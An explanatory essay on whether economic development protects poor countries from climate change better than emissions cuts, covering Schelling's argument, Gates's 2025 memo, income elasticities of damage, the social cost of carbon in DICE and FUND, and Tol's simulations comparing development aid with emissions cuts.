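# Economic development as adaptation, and the claim that growth beats emissions cuts

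## The claim that growth beats emissions cuts, and where it comes from

Climate change harms poor countries more than rich ones. The same storm, drought or heatwave kills more people where houses are flimsy, clinics are far away and most families live on what they grow. Some economists therefore argue that a poor country's best protection against a changing climate is to become richer, and that rich countries that want to help should put development ahead of cuts in greenhouse gases. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2005, set out the argument in a series of papers that began in 1983. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, revived it in an October 2025 memo that drew both applause and anger.

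People use the claim that growth beats emissions cuts to mean at least three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

### One flood, two towns

Suppose a river bursts its banks and puts a metre of water into two towns, one rich and one poor. The flood is the *hazard*, the damaging event itself. The people and property in its path are the *exposure*. *Vulnerability* is the harm per unit of hazard and exposure. With imaginary figures:

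| | Rich town | Poor town |
|---|---|---|
| People in the water | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Deaths | 1 | 50 |
| Property in the water | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Property lost | $100 million | $20 million |
| Share of that property lost | 10% | 40% |

The poor town is far more vulnerable, measured by either deaths or the share of property lost. But the rich town loses five times as many dollars because it had twenty times as much property. Two economists can therefore disagree about whether wealth reduces damage if one measures damage in dollars and the other in deaths.

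*Mitigation* means reducing greenhouse gas emissions so that the climate changes less. It makes hazards such as floods rarer or less severe than they would have been, and it does so worldwide, but mostly decades later. *Adaptation* means changing behaviour, infrastructure or institutions to reduce the harm from a given change in climate, for example by building a levee, installing a warning siren or putting a house on stilts. A town's ability to adapt, called its *adaptive capacity*, depends on its money, technology, skills and institutions. A rich town has plenty of this capacity even before it considers climate change, which is why some people regard development as a form of adaptation.

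Because the benefits of mitigation come late, any comparison with development depends on *discounting*, which means counting a future benefit for less than the same benefit today. At 3% a year, $100 million of flood damage avoided fifty years from now is worth about $23 million today. At 1% a year, it is worth about $61 million. Economists give two reasons for discounting. Many apply a *pure rate of time preference*, which counts future welfare for less just because it comes later. They also expect people in the future to be richer, and an extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one. An *integrated assessment model*, a computer model that links the economy, emissions, the climate and climate damage, uses a discount rate to compare the cost of cutting emissions now with the damage avoided later.

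Schelling thought this method misdescribed the problem. In *Intergenerational and International Discounting* (2000), he pointed out that for at least fifty years the rich countries would bear the cost of cutting emissions, while the benefits would go to countries that are now poor. Time preference concerns when a person would rather consume, so it has no bearing on a gift to somebody else. Cutting emissions is then a form of foreign aid, a transfer from richer people to poorer ones. On that view, a dollar does more good for a Bangladeshi in 2075 than for an American today, which favours mitigation, but it does even more good for a Bangladeshi today, who is poorer than either.

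### Schelling's argument

Schelling first wrote on the subject in a chapter of *Changing Climate*, a 1983 report of the US National Academy of Sciences. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) describes how the report was made. Schelling returned to the subject for more than twenty years, and his core argument hardly changed. He thought that people who worry about the climate of 2080 tend to picture its effects on today's society.

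In an early 1990s encyclopedia article on the Econlib site, Schelling imagined that the warming scientists expected by 2080 had already happened since 1900. He thought a farm couple of seventy-five, still living on the land where they were born, would probably not count the climate among the most dramatic changes of their lives, because the tractor and electric light would have mattered much more. In *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?* (2005), he retold the story with an aged farmer who has snow tyres, a heated car, antibiotics and most of his own teeth. The farmer's methods have changed so much that he cannot tell how the weather affected his yields.

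Farming and forestry made up less than 3% of American output when Schelling wrote the Econlib article. If farm productivity fell by a third over half a century, he estimated, Americans would reach in 2051 the income per head that they would otherwise have reached in 2050. A third of 3% is 1%, and ordinary growth makes that up in about a year. But the 3% reflects the price of food when food is plentiful, and in a real shortage the price would rise, making the loss larger. The calculation works for moderate damage in a rich country, the case Schelling had in mind.

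He stressed that poor countries were more exposed to climate. Farming supported 30% or more of the population in much of the developing world, and the diseases that insects and parasites carry there respond to climate. But dependence on farming was shrinking. If incomes in those countries grew over the next forty years as they had over the previous forty, people would leave the land for work that depends little on the weather, and governments would have more to spend on coping. He concluded that poor countries' "best defense against climate change will be their own continued development."

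Schelling's favourite illustration for health was Singapore and Malaysia, which share a climate and are separated by a kilometre of sea. He observed that they had also been alike in development forty years before he wrote *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?*. Since then, Singapore had grown spectacularly and had virtually no malaria, while Malaysia still had a serious problem. He added that measles kills children in poor countries largely because they are malnourished and already ill, and that development cures both conditions. Two countries are too few to test the claim, and Schelling conceded that Singapore had the advantage of being small as well as rich, which makes mosquitoes easier to control.

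In 1984 he wrote that anyone responsible for Bangladesh has to care more about floods in the next twenty or thirty years than about floods in the middle of the twenty-first century, and would rather have help now. The Econlib article says that if rich countries were ready to spend $200 billion a year on cutting emissions to help poor countries fifty years later, the poor countries would probably clamour to have the money at once. His criterion, stated in 1992, was that money should go to cutting emissions only when that seems likely to add more to poor countries' future development than investing in their development directly.

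Schelling did not oppose mitigation. In a chapter called *Climate Change*, he listed energy research among the urgent tasks and called for governments to pay for it jointly. He complained that climate was almost the only field in which people treated uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, whereas they take precautions against terrorism and disease. He also named a danger that development could not deal with, the collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, which might raise the sea by about twenty feet. Dikes might save Manhattan, but in Bangladesh they would trap the rivers behind them, and tens of millions of people would have to move or die. Development also protects only the countries that achieve it. The American Security Project's *The Capacity to Adapt* quotes a later article in which Schelling wrote that it would be "a true catastrophe" if a billion of the poorest people lost half their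 income to failing harvests.

### The Paradox and the Conjecture

Two puzzles from these papers are now named after Schelling. In *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling* (2026), the economist Richard Tol writes that he believes another economist, Charles Kolstad, coined *Schelling Paradox* in 2012, and that Tol and David Anthoff coined *Schelling's Conjecture* the same year. Tol is partisan here, since he began FUND, an integrated assessment model that follows Schelling in making regions less vulnerable as they grow richer.

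The Paradox concerns motives. Rich countries give little aid and keep most poor migrants out, which suggests they are not very concerned about the world's poor. Yet many people in those countries want large sacrifices to protect poor people's grandchildren, who will probably be better off than their grandparents. Schelling found it strange to give up one or two per cent of national income for fifty years to help future Indians and Indonesians, but not even a tenth of that to help those alive now.

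Tol rejects each of the possible answers. One is that climate change is in the news every day, while people have grown used to poverty. He accepts that this may explain what people feel, though as far as he knows nobody has tested it, but he denies that it can justify a policy. A more serious answer is that the unborn deserve special protection because they cannot protect themselves. Tol replies that protecting a child at its mother's expense is bad for the child, whose income will depend on hers, and that if climate change violates the rights of future people, poverty violates the rights of their ancestors. Tol assumes here that the mother bears the cost. Schelling expected rich countries to bear it, in which case she loses only if they would otherwise have sent the money to her.

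Another objection is that doing harm is different from failing to help. People in rich countries emitted much of the greenhouse gas but, on this view, did not cause the poverty. Tol answers that theology condemns both kinds of sin, and that the categories can be reversed, since failing to cut emissions is an omission and stopping a migrant at the border is an act. This seems to be the weakest of his rebuttals. A factory owner who floods the neighbours' fields does not make up for it by giving to a better charity, and calling the flood a failure to prevent flooding does not change the fact that the owner caused it. Schelling's point can survive as an argument about compensation, since a neighbour might well prefer cash now to a dry field later. But with climate change, the cash would go to people alive today, and most of the people harmed are not yet born.

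Another answer is that climate change is irreversible. Under uncertainty, this does alter the best path for emissions, but Tol responds that it gives no generation a special moral status and that poverty traps are irreversible too. Psychologists have also suggested that people choose less selfishly when they decide for distant generations. Tol thinks this holds in the very long run but much less over the next few generations, the span that matters for climate policy, because people are attached to their own grandchildren.

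The Conjecture is the hypothesis that development reduces climate harm in poor countries more effectively than emissions cuts do. It is about what works, regardless of motives. Schelling gave reasons for believing it but never tested it. Tol considers the question largely unanswered, and the few tests, all his own, give mixed results that vary by country and circumstance.

Tol attributes the neglect partly to DICE, the model that most climate economists borrow. In DICE, which William Nordhaus built, climate damage is a share of income that depends only on temperature, so a country gains no protection by growing. This assumption substantially affects the *social cost of carbon*, the present value of the damage from one more tonne emitted. Tol finds that estimates that let vulnerability fall with growth are $126 per tonne of carbon lower (about $34 per tonne of carbon dioxide) than estimates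 that hold it constant. Estimates that assume growth makes societies more vulnerable are $58 per tonne of carbon higher. Nordhaus told Tol that his reason was technical, because if growth both raised emissions and lowered vulnerability, the model might have several optimal policies instead of one. Tol reran a version of DICE with falling vulnerability and still found a single optimum. Emissions cuts in that model cost too little to slow growth enough to leave anyone materially more vulnerable, which counts against the claim that climate policy endangers the poor by making them poorer.

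### Three claims in one

"Growth protects people from climate change" can mean any of the following.

The vulnerability claim is that richer societies are less vulnerable. Supporting it requires records of similar hazards striking similar numbers of people at different income levels, and a way to separate the effect of income from the effects of the competent governments and warning systems that tend to come with it. Tol knows of nobody who disputes that poorer countries are more vulnerable.

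Showing that further growth will reduce total climate harm takes more than evidence of falling vulnerability, because growth also puts more buildings on the flood plain and, for as long as it runs on fossil fuels, worsens the hazard. If exposure rises by 3% a year and the hazard by 1%, vulnerability has to fall by about 4% a year to keep harm level. The evidence has to cover changes in all three together and distinguish between kinds of harm. Tol notes that in Bangladesh the death toll of a great cyclone or flood has dropped from hundreds of thousands to hundreds, mainly thanks to early warning and shelters, while material damage from floods remains a major problem.

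*A dollar spent on development prevents more climate harm than a dollar spent on emissions cuts.* This claim is Schelling's Conjecture. Supporting it requires knowing how much an extra dollar of aid improves incomes or health, how much and for how long that improvement reduces climate harm, and how much harm the same dollar would have prevented if spent on a particular emissions cut. Neither of the other claims implies it. Growth could halve a country's heat deaths, but aid could still be a poor way to prevent them if it did little to speed up growth.

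It is also easy to mistake the per-dollar claim for the broader claim that development protects people from the climate. A dollar of measles vaccine may do more good than a dollar of solar subsidy, which would be an excellent reason to buy the vaccine, even if it prevents almost no climate harm. Similarly, in Schelling's $200 billion example, poor countries would clamour for the money because they have many uses for it.

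### From Schelling to Gates

Before Gates, Bjorn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, did more than any other writer to popularise the argument. In *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001) he argued that the money needed for the Kyoto Protocol could do more good if spent on clean water and sanitation. In 2004 his Copenhagen Consensus project asked a panel of economists, including Schelling, how to spend an extra $50 billion on the world's problems. They ranked HIV prevention first and the climate proposals last. In a 2007 paper, Indur Goklany, an analyst at the US Department of the Interior, pointed out that most of the hunger and malaria projected for the 2080s would occur even without warming. Emissions cuts can remove only the part that warming adds, so he preferred to attack hunger and malaria directly. Both men were addressing the broader question of how different ways of doing good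 compare.

In *Three tough truths about climate* (2025), Gates mixes the broad question with the narrow one. He published the memo on his website, Gates Notes, on 28 October 2025, and addressed it to the delegates of COP30, the UN climate summit in Belém, Brazil. He summed up his thesis as "development is adaptation". He wrote that climate change will have serious consequences, above all for the poorest, but that it will not end civilisation and will not be the biggest threat to most poor people. Hot weather kills around 500,000 people a year and natural disasters directly kill 40,000 to 50,000, while the health problems of poverty kill about 8 million. Aid budgets are shrinking, and Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, will have 25% less money over five years. So he wants every climate project to compete on lives saved and improved per dollar, with health and farming among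 the top priorities.

In the memo, Gates also argues at length for mitigation. He calls every tenth of a degree of avoided warming "hugely beneficial" and wants the world to reach zero emissions. He would get there through innovation that cuts the *Green Premium*, the extra cost of doing something the clean way, to zero in electricity, manufacturing, farming, transport and buildings, and he asks governments to protect the funding and policies that help. Over a decade, the International Energy Agency's forecast for carbon dioxide emissions in 2040 fell from 50 billion tonnes a year to 30 billion, and he credits much of that fall to cheaper solar, wind, batteries and electric cars. He objects to a focus on near-term emissions goals and on projects that achieve little for the money, but he should not be counted as believing that growth beats all emissions cuts per dollar.

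Gates's main evidence for "development is adaptation" is a projection by the Climate Impact Lab at the University of Chicago, in which expected economic growth in poor countries cuts projected deaths from climate change by more than half. He concludes that faster growth would cut them further. That may be true, but the projection doesn't establish it, because it compares a future with growth to one without it, and growth beyond the forecast might not bring the same protection. The projection also doesn't show how much warming the extra growth would cause or what the same money would achieve if spent on cutting emissions.

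One of his examples of climate policy hurting the poor is also weak. He writes that a low-income country banned synthetic fertiliser to cut emissions and its harvests collapsed. Changemakr Asia identifies the country as Sri Lanka and describes the 2021 ban, which the government reversed after eight months, as a way to promote organic farming. He put the broad question most simply when he told reporters that he would accept a tenth of a degree more warming in exchange for the end of malaria, a remark recorded in SDG News' *Bill Gates to World Leaders* (2025). Most people would probably accept that too, but no government faces that choice.

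### The replies to Gates

Some readers agreed with the memo. The geographer Mike Hulme, in *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, wrote "I fully agree" and said he had been making very similar points for years. Abramson (2025), the dean of the Columbia Climate School, praised the memo in *Fortune*. The magazine later added that Abramson had advised Gates's climate investment fund and that Gates is a major donor to the school. Others were furious. According to an essay on the website of CRI (2025), many critics saw defeatism, or one more billionaire bending to Donald Trump, who liked the memo. The climate economist Gernot Wagner, in *How to Measure Climate Progress*, called the memo "less blueprint than Rorschach test", since anyone can quote the half they like.

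The most substantial objection, as SDG News summarised it, is that delaying mitigation increases later harm to the very communities Gates wants to protect. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a poor country that spends thirty years growing richer may then face a worse hazard. Whether it suffers less harm overall depends on how fast its vulnerability falls compared with how fast the hazard grows. The dispute is therefore about the total-harm claim, which evidence can at least partly settle.

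A reply in Worth agreed that human welfare belongs at the centre of climate policy and that funds are scarce, but objected to limiting the debate to how existing money is divided. This matters for the per-dollar claim because money not spent on a wind farm in Germany would fund a clinic in Malawi only if someone sent it there, and Gates himself says rich countries are sending less.

Gates has, if anything, moved towards stressing the mitigation half. Bloomberg's *Gates Warns ‘Market Forces’ Not Enough to Address Climate Change* (2026) reports that he wrote in his January 2026 annual letter that markets do not properly reward the invention of low-emission technology and that government policy in rich countries is still critical. The development half remains, and in November 2026 Diniar's *Bill Gates Tinjau Ulang Strategi Iklim, Desak Negara Kaya Buka Akses Energi* (2026), in the Indonesian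 newspaper *Jawa Pos*, reported his call to put human welfare and fair access to energy first.

COP31, the next UN climate summit, took place the same month. PBS News' *Experts say failed climate talks could worsen inequality, but progress not stalled* (2026) reported that dozens of countries objected to the final text because it neither mentioned fossil fuels nor increased financial help for poorer countries. Delegates who wanted mitigation and those who wanted money for development both got less than they wanted. In *COP 31 and the drift from mitigation to adaptation*, George Marshall (2026) complained that the discussion was shifting towards adaptation. He expected to hear praise of human adaptability from the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that opposes climate policy, but was more surprised to hear it from Inger Andersen, the head of the UN Environment Programme.

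## Theory: when does extra income lower climate damage?

Economists usually express the protection that growth gives as a single number. The *income elasticity of damage* is the percentage change in climate damage when income rises by 1% and the climate stays the same. In its simplest form the relationship is

D = f(T) × Y^e

where D is damage in dollars, T is warming, Y is income and e is the elasticity. The term f(T) covers everything that depends on the climate alone. Suppose income doubles while the temperature and the population stay the same. Dollar damage changes by a factor of 2^e. Damage as a share of income is D/Y, which equals f(T) × Y^(e−1), so the share changes by a factor of 2^(e−1).

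| Elasticity of dollar damage (e) | Dollar damage when income doubles | Damage as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |
| 1 | up 100% | unchanged |
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 0 | unchanged | down 50% |
| −0.5 | down 29% | down 65% |

"Less vulnerable" can therefore mean losing fewer dollars or losing a smaller share of income. If the elasticity is between 0 and 1, growth raises the dollars lost but lowers the share of income lost, so reports of record storm losses and of falling vulnerability can both be correct for the same country. Growth reduces the dollars lost only if the elasticity is below 0. In the imaginary flood, a place with twenty times the property had five times the loss, which is an elasticity of about 0.54 with respect to property. For deaths, the same comparison gives an elasticity of about −1.3.

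Deaths complicate the dollar measure because economists put a money value on them, often a higher one in richer countries. If doubling income halves the number of deaths but also doubles the value placed on each, dollar damage does not change. The income elasticity of dollar damage can therefore be near 0 even when deaths fall sharply.

Comparing climate damage with the cost of cutting emissions requires measuring the damage in dollars. For welfare, damage as a share of income is usually a better measure, because losing $100 hurts a poor family more than a rich one.

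### What the models assume

In DICE, e equals 1 because temperature alone sets the share of income lost. The same is true of GIVE, a model from 2022. A regional version of DICE gives poorer regions proportionally higher damage but, as Tol points out, does not reduce their vulnerability as they grow richer.

There are good reasons to expect an elasticity below 1. Tol's *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (2022) lists three causes of poor countries' vulnerability: they depend more on farming and other work exposed to the weather, they tend to be hot already, and they have less capacity to adapt. Growth can reduce the dependence on exposed work and increase the capacity to adapt, but it does not make a country cooler. A comparison of rich and poor countries will therefore overstate how much growth reduces climate damage unless it separates the effects of poverty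 and heat, as Tol tries to do by including both income and temperature in his regression.

The FUND model has no single income elasticity of damage because it covers farming, forestry, storms, water, energy use, the coast, ecosystems and several diseases separately, and each responds to development differently (Anthoff and Tol, 2011, *Schelling's Conjecture on Climate and Development*). Deaths from diarrhoea and malaria fall rapidly as very poor regions grow. Farm damage has an elasticity below 1. Losses of species, wetlands and dry land, and migration forced by sea level rise, have elasticities above 1.

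The overall elasticity is the average of the sector elasticities, weighted by each sector's share of total damage, and growth changes those shares. For example, a hypothetical country whose temperature stays fixed loses $80 million a year to disease, with an elasticity of −1, and $20 million to crop failure, with an elasticity of 0.5.

| Income, relative to the start | Disease damage | Crop damage | Total | Overall elasticity |
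|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 million | $20 million | $100 million | −0.70 |
| 4 | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million | 0 |
| 16 | $5 million | $80 million | $85 million | 0.41 |

Growth lowers total damage until income has quadrupled and then raises it, because by that point there is little disease left to prevent. This is roughly why, in FUND, extra income reduces total dollar damage only in very poor regions and only for a few decades.

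FUND also assumes that the same elasticities describe both a region growing richer over time and the differences between richer and poorer countries. *National social cost of carbon* (2025) uses this assumption, which Hwang and Tol call ergodicity, to split the model's 16 regions into 198 countries. Schelling's comparison of Singapore with Malaysia depends on it too, since he used the difference between two countries to infer what growth would do to one of them. The assumption fails if today's poor countries differ from rich countries in ways that growth will not remove.

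Sterner and Persson's *An Even Sterner Review* (2008) reaches the opposite conclusion about how damage grows. According to Anthoff and Tol, the paper replaces the usual measure of welfare in DICE with one that depends on both consumption and environmental quality. Economic growth produces more cars and telephones but no more coral reefs, so reefs become scarcer relative to everything else, and people will give up more consumption to keep one.

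How much the value of a fixed piece of nature rises with consumption depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily consumption makes up for lost nature. In the standard form of this welfare function, the elasticity of that value with respect to consumption is 1/σ. Doubling consumption therefore quadruples the value of the reef if σ is 0.5, but raises it by only 41% if σ is 2. So for this kind of damage, the dispute over e is about whether richer people can buy something nearly as good as what they lost.

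Anthoff and Tol object that Sterner and Persson's numbers are not based on any empirical estimate of climate damage, so they show only that scarcity could matter. That seems fair. "More vulnerable" is also an odd description of the result, because the reef dies at the same temperature however rich the country is. Growth has made people value the reef more but has not harmed it further. That strengthens the case for emissions cuts, since income cannot replace the reef, but it gives no reason to keep anyone poor. It is also compatible with Schelling's argument, which was mainly about farming and disease.

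### What Tol's −0.36 measures

Tol's usual figure for the elasticity, −0.36, must refer to damage as a share of income. When Tol sets the elasticity to 0 in DICE2016, the 2016 version of the model, he reproduces Nordhaus's results almost exactly, and in those results damage is a constant share of income. Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, also use −0.36 and describe 0 as the case where rich and poor are equally vulnerable, which fits only the share. The figure is easy to misread as referring to dollar damage, which would mean that doubling income cuts the dollars lost by 22% and would strongly support the idea that growth reduces total harm.

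Adding 1 to the elasticity of damage as a share of income, −0.36, gives the elasticity of damage in dollars, 0.64. A doubling of income then raises damage by 56% in dollars and lowers it by 22% as a share of income. Anthoff and Tol had used the dollar elasticity, which is 1 in DICE, so their estimates are comparable with Tol's recent ones only after conversion.

The figure comes from *Methodological issues in natural disaster loss normalisation studies*, a 2021 comment by Botzen, Estrada and Tol on how researchers adjust disaster losses for economic growth. Tol applies it to climate damage as a whole. That is a large extrapolation, because malaria and harvests may not respond to income the way storm losses do.

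Even if the figure is right, growth gives only modest protection. Suppose a country's income grows by 3% a year for fifty years, to 4.4 times its starting level, while warming increases from 1.5°C to 2.5°C. Suppose also that f(T) rises with the square of warming, as it does in DICE, so that it becomes 2.8 times as large. Income growth alone would multiply the share of income lost by 0.59, so the two effects together raise the share by about 63%. The share would stay level only if the dollar elasticity were about 0.3. This calculation leaves out the warming that growth itself causes.

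### What the assumption does to the social cost of carbon

The gaps in the social cost of carbon that Tol reports between rising, constant and falling vulnerability come from averages across published studies, not from his rerun of DICE. *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* (Tol, 2024) collects 14,884 estimates from 528 papers, with a mean of $411 per tonne of carbon ($112 per tonne of carbon dioxide). About 81.5% of the estimates hold vulnerability constant, 17% let it fall with income and 1.5% let it rise. Estimates with falling vulnerability average $124 per tonne of carbon less than those with constant vulnerability, and estimates with rising vulnerability average $47 more. These gaps differ slightly from those in Tol's later paper.

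These averages do not isolate the effect of vulnerability. Tol says FUND is the only model that consistently lets vulnerability fall, but it also differs from DICE in many other ways. However, he cites a 2017 study by Diaz and Moore, who found that the assumed elasticity explained most of the difference between DICE, FUND and a third model, PAGE.

Agarwala and Tol made a cleaner comparison by changing only the elasticity in one model. Dollar amounts are in 2005 dollars.

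| Elasticity of damage as a share of income | Elasticity of dollar damage | Social cost per tonne of carbon | Per tonne of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.36 | 1.36 | $51.58 | $14.1 |
| 0 | 1 | $15.66 | $4.3 |
| −0.36 | 0.64 | $6.74 | $1.8 |
| −0.72 | 0.28 | $4.88 | $1.3 |
| −1.44 | −0.44 | $13.38 | $3.6 |

Replacing constant vulnerability with Tol's usual income elasticity cuts the social cost of carbon by 57%, but the social cost rises again when the elasticity becomes very steep. This is probably because Agarwala and Tol also use the elasticity to divide damage among countries, and a steep one assigns more of it to the poorest. As the elasticity goes from −0.36 to −1.44, Ethiopia's part of the social cost rises from about 1 cent to 44 cents per tonne of carbon, while the American part falls from $1.29 to $0.19. If poverty makes people extremely vulnerable, growth protects them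 a lot, but emissions also harm them a lot before their incomes rise.

The same effect may explain a result that seems to contradict the table. When Hwang and Tol changed the elasticity from 0 to −0.36, the world total rose slightly, from $8.4 to $8.9 per tonne of carbon dioxide (about $31 to $33 per tonne of carbon). Damage in poorer countries went up by more than damage in richer ones came down.

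Agarwala and Tol attribute their low default figure, about $7 per tonne of carbon, mainly to the assumption that growth reduces relative damage. But their other assumptions about damage and discounting must matter more, because they still get less than $16 with constant vulnerability. That is a small fraction of the $411 average in Tol's database, and neither inflation nor the difference in emission years comes close to explaining the gap.

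They also compare scenarios. The social cost is $3.98 per tonne of carbon in a scenario with rapid growth and rapid warming, and $7.87 in one with fairly slow growth and fairly strong warming. They conclude from this that growth outweighs the warming. But some of the difference must come from discounting, because their method discounts future damage more heavily when incomes grow faster.

### Nordhaus's worry about several optima

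Nordhaus feared that there could be several optimal policies because of how models like DICE search for the best one. A computer starts with one path of emissions cuts and keeps adjusting it until no small change raises welfare. If growth lowers vulnerability, two different paths might meet that test. In one, the world cuts emissions hard and stays cooler, but grows more slowly and so remains more vulnerable. In the other, it cuts little and becomes hotter, richer and better protected. The computer could stop at the worse path without finding the better one. This cannot happen if vulnerability is constant or rising.

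Tol took the best path of emissions cuts in DICE2016, scaled the cuts in every period up or down by the same factor, and calculated welfare for each factor. With his elasticity of −0.36, welfare had a single peak, which he took as the optimum.

If emissions cuts made the world 2% poorer and climate damage was 3% of income, then at an elasticity of −0.36 the lost income would raise the damage share to about 3.02%. An increase that small can hardly create a second summit.

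Tol only scaled one path up and down, so a second optimum could exist among paths he didn't test, such as those that cut emissions early and relax later, or the reverse. DICE also treats the world as a single economy. A poor country could fare much worse than the world average if a high carbon price took a tenth of people's income and most of its climate damage was disease.

### Dividing money between growth and adaptation

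A government can also pay for protection directly, which leaves less to spend on roads and factories. *Adaptation to climate change and economic growth in developing countries* (Millner and Dietz, 2014) models this choice for a poor region whose own emissions are too small to affect the climate much. The paper aims to settle an argument between people who think development is the best adaptation and people, many in development agencies, who think climate change will hold back development unless countries adapt deliberately.

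The model economy has two kinds of capital. *Vulnerable capital* is ordinary productive capital, which the climate can damage. *Adaptive capital* produces nothing extra in today's climate but reduces the damage when the climate changes. One project can contain both. If the best height for a dam is 8 metres in today's climate and 10 metres in a drier future climate, the first 8 metres are vulnerable capital and the last 2 are adaptive capital.

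The fraction of output that survives climate change is

(1 + g) / (1 + g + f)

where f increases with warming and g increases with adaptive capital. If f is 0.1 and there is no adaptive capital, the country loses about 9% of its output. Enough adaptive capital to bring g to 1 cuts the loss to just under 5%. Each further dollar of adaptive capital helps less than the one before. Leaving aside the cost of building quickly, the best plan divides investment so that the last dollar in each kind of capital earns the same return after wear and tear.

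In this model, growth makes adaptation more worthwhile because there is more output to protect. For example, a sea wall that costs $10 million a year and saves a city 1% of its income is a poor investment if the city earns $500 million a year, but a good one if it earns $2 billion. Millner and Dietz show that when temperatures and the economy are both rising, a country should very probably build more adaptive capital than it needs to replace what wears out. This counts against the strongest version of "development is adaptation", in which a country spends nothing specifically on adaptation.

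For sub-Saharan Africa, the model's best plan has adaptive capital growing roughly 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points a year faster than vulnerable capital over the first fifty years. But adaptive capital stays below 1% of the economy for a century. Both camps can find some support in this result, since dedicated adaptation should grow fast but nearly all investment should still go into ordinary development.

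The numbers depend heavily on the model's starting point. Millner and Dietz assume that the region starts with only $0.50 of adaptive capital per person, so rapid percentage growth in that capital is unsurprising. For the simulations, they also chose an equation in which the first dollar of adaptation has an infinite return, which guarantees that the best plan includes some adaptation. Their general argument for adaptation does not need that assumption. They tested many assumptions and found that only the starting stock of adaptive capital and its effectiveness in reducing damage could change the shape of the result.

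A more basic difficulty is that the equation for the surviving fraction does not include vulnerable capital so, as in DICE, building more factories or clinics leaves the share of output lost unchanged. Millner and Dietz reply that the damage estimates they borrowed from other models already allow for falling vulnerability, for instance because farming shrinks as a share of the economy. That helps estimate the damage the region should expect along its usual growth path, but not how much protection an extra dollar of ordinary investment would bring, which someone choosing between a clinic and a sea wall wants to know.

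The 1% figure excludes investments that reduce vulnerability to today's climate, because Millner and Dietz count those as development. A cyclone shelter in Bangladesh that is worth building for this year's storms therefore counts as development, as roads and factories do, even though its only purpose is to protect people from the weather. A finance minister who misread the result as permission to spend 99% of the budget on general growth would build too few shelters.

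Millner and Dietz also used their simulations to compare a future of unrestrained emissions with one that keeps carbon dioxide at 1.5 times its preindustrial level. Lower emissions raised the region's welfare by more than the best possible adaptation did in either future. They took this as evidence against the view that countries can deal with climate change through adaptation alone. But their model includes no cost for cutting emissions, so the result cannot show whether a dollar spent on cutting emissions does more good than a dollar spent on development.

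### When ordinary growth is enough

Growth can prevent most of the damage where poverty itself is the cause and families or governments will remove that cause anyway as they get richer. Diarrhoea is the clearest case, because a country provides clean water and clinics whatever it expects the climate to do. Growth may also be enough where people can adjust from one season to the next. Millner and Dietz call this *flow adaptation*, and their examples include changing crop varieties and using more cooling. The costs and benefits come in the same period, so a farmer with some savings and a seed merchant nearby can wait to see how the weather changes before switching varieties.

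Dedicated adaptation is worthwhile when protection is expensive, lasts for decades and has little use in the present climate, like the last two metres of the dam. Private investors will often leave such projects to the state. How early to begin depends on how costly it is to build quickly. If a government could build all its sea walls in one year at the normal price, it should wait until shortly before it needed them. Planning delays, tight budgets and corruption make hurried public building expensive, so Millner and Dietz favour many small, early investments. A country that expects to be rich by 2060 may therefore still need to start building its sea walls while it is poor.

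## Simulations comparing development aid with emissions cuts

Testing Schelling's Conjecture means comparing how much climate damage a given sum avoids when spent on development and when spent on emissions cuts. Tol (2003), in *Emission abatement versus development as strategies to reduce vulnerability to climate change*, made this comparison with an early version of FUND that divided the world into nine regions. The paper appeared in a journal in 2005 and still seems to contain the only simulation that compares the two dollar for dollar.

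### The break-even rule

Tol calculated two numbers for each poor region. S is the present value of the damage the region suffers from one more tonne of carbon, and r is the climate damage it avoids when donors invest one more dollar in its development. Higher wages and better schools count towards r only if they reduce climate damage.

Suppose that cutting emissions by one more tonne costs M dollars. A dollar then removes 1/M tonnes and saves the region S/M dollars of damage. Development prevents more damage if

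r > S/M

which is the same as M > S/r. The ratio S/r is therefore a break-even price. Development wins if emissions cuts cost more than that, and the cuts win if they cost less.

With a pure rate of time preference of 1%, cutting a tonne of carbon avoids $1.46 of damage in Africa (S), and spending a dollar on development avoids $1.75 (r). If cuts cost $20 per tonne of carbon, a dollar spent on them avoids only about 7 cents of damage there. Cuts would match development if they cost 83 cents per tonne of carbon, or about 23 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide.

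Under this rule, development looks better as emissions cuts become more expensive, even though it is no more effective than before. A cut that costs nothing, such as switching to a stove that saves as much in fuel as it costs to buy, beats any amount of aid in a region that warming harms. If Gates's clean technologies brought the Green Premium down to zero, they would also beat aid there.

### Africa, Latin America and Asia

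Tol compared a price of $1 per tonne of carbon ($0.27 per tonne of carbon dioxide), which he regarded as a very modest climate policy, with a price of $20 ($5.45), which he regarded as roughly as ambitious as the Kyoto Protocol. The table shows how many cents of climate damage each dollar prevents in the region named. A minus sign means the dollar adds damage.

| Region and rate of time preference | Development | Emissions cuts at $1/tC | Emissions cuts at $20/tC | Break-even price per tC |
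|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, 0% | 308 | 244 | 12.2 | $0.79 |
| Africa, 1% | 175 | 146 | 7.3 | $0.83 |
| Africa, 3% | 63 | 60 | 3.0 | $0.95 |
| Latin America, 0% | 5 | 110 | 5.5 | $22 |
| Latin America, 1% | 8 | 66 | 3.3 | about $8 |
| Latin America, 3% | 6 | 25 | 1.3 | about $4 |
| South and Southeast Asia, 1% | −8 | −3 | −0.15 | none |
| China and other centrally planned Asia, 1% | −41 | −28 | −1.4 | none |

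In Africa, development aid is slightly more effective than emissions cuts at $1 and more than twenty times as effective at $20. Nearly all of the benefit comes from better health. Tol writes that the investment is not worthwhile at a 3% rate because each dollar returns only 63 cents, but that figure excludes any benefits to Africans beyond those related to climate.

In Africa, a higher rate of time preference does little to favour development aid over emissions cuts. Raising the rate from 0% to 3% shrinks the returns to both by about the same proportion because, although aid arrives now, the climate damage it prevents is also mostly in the future.

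A dollar spent on development gives Latin America only 5 to 8 cents of protection. Emissions cuts are far better for the region at $1 and slightly better even at $20 if there is no time preference.

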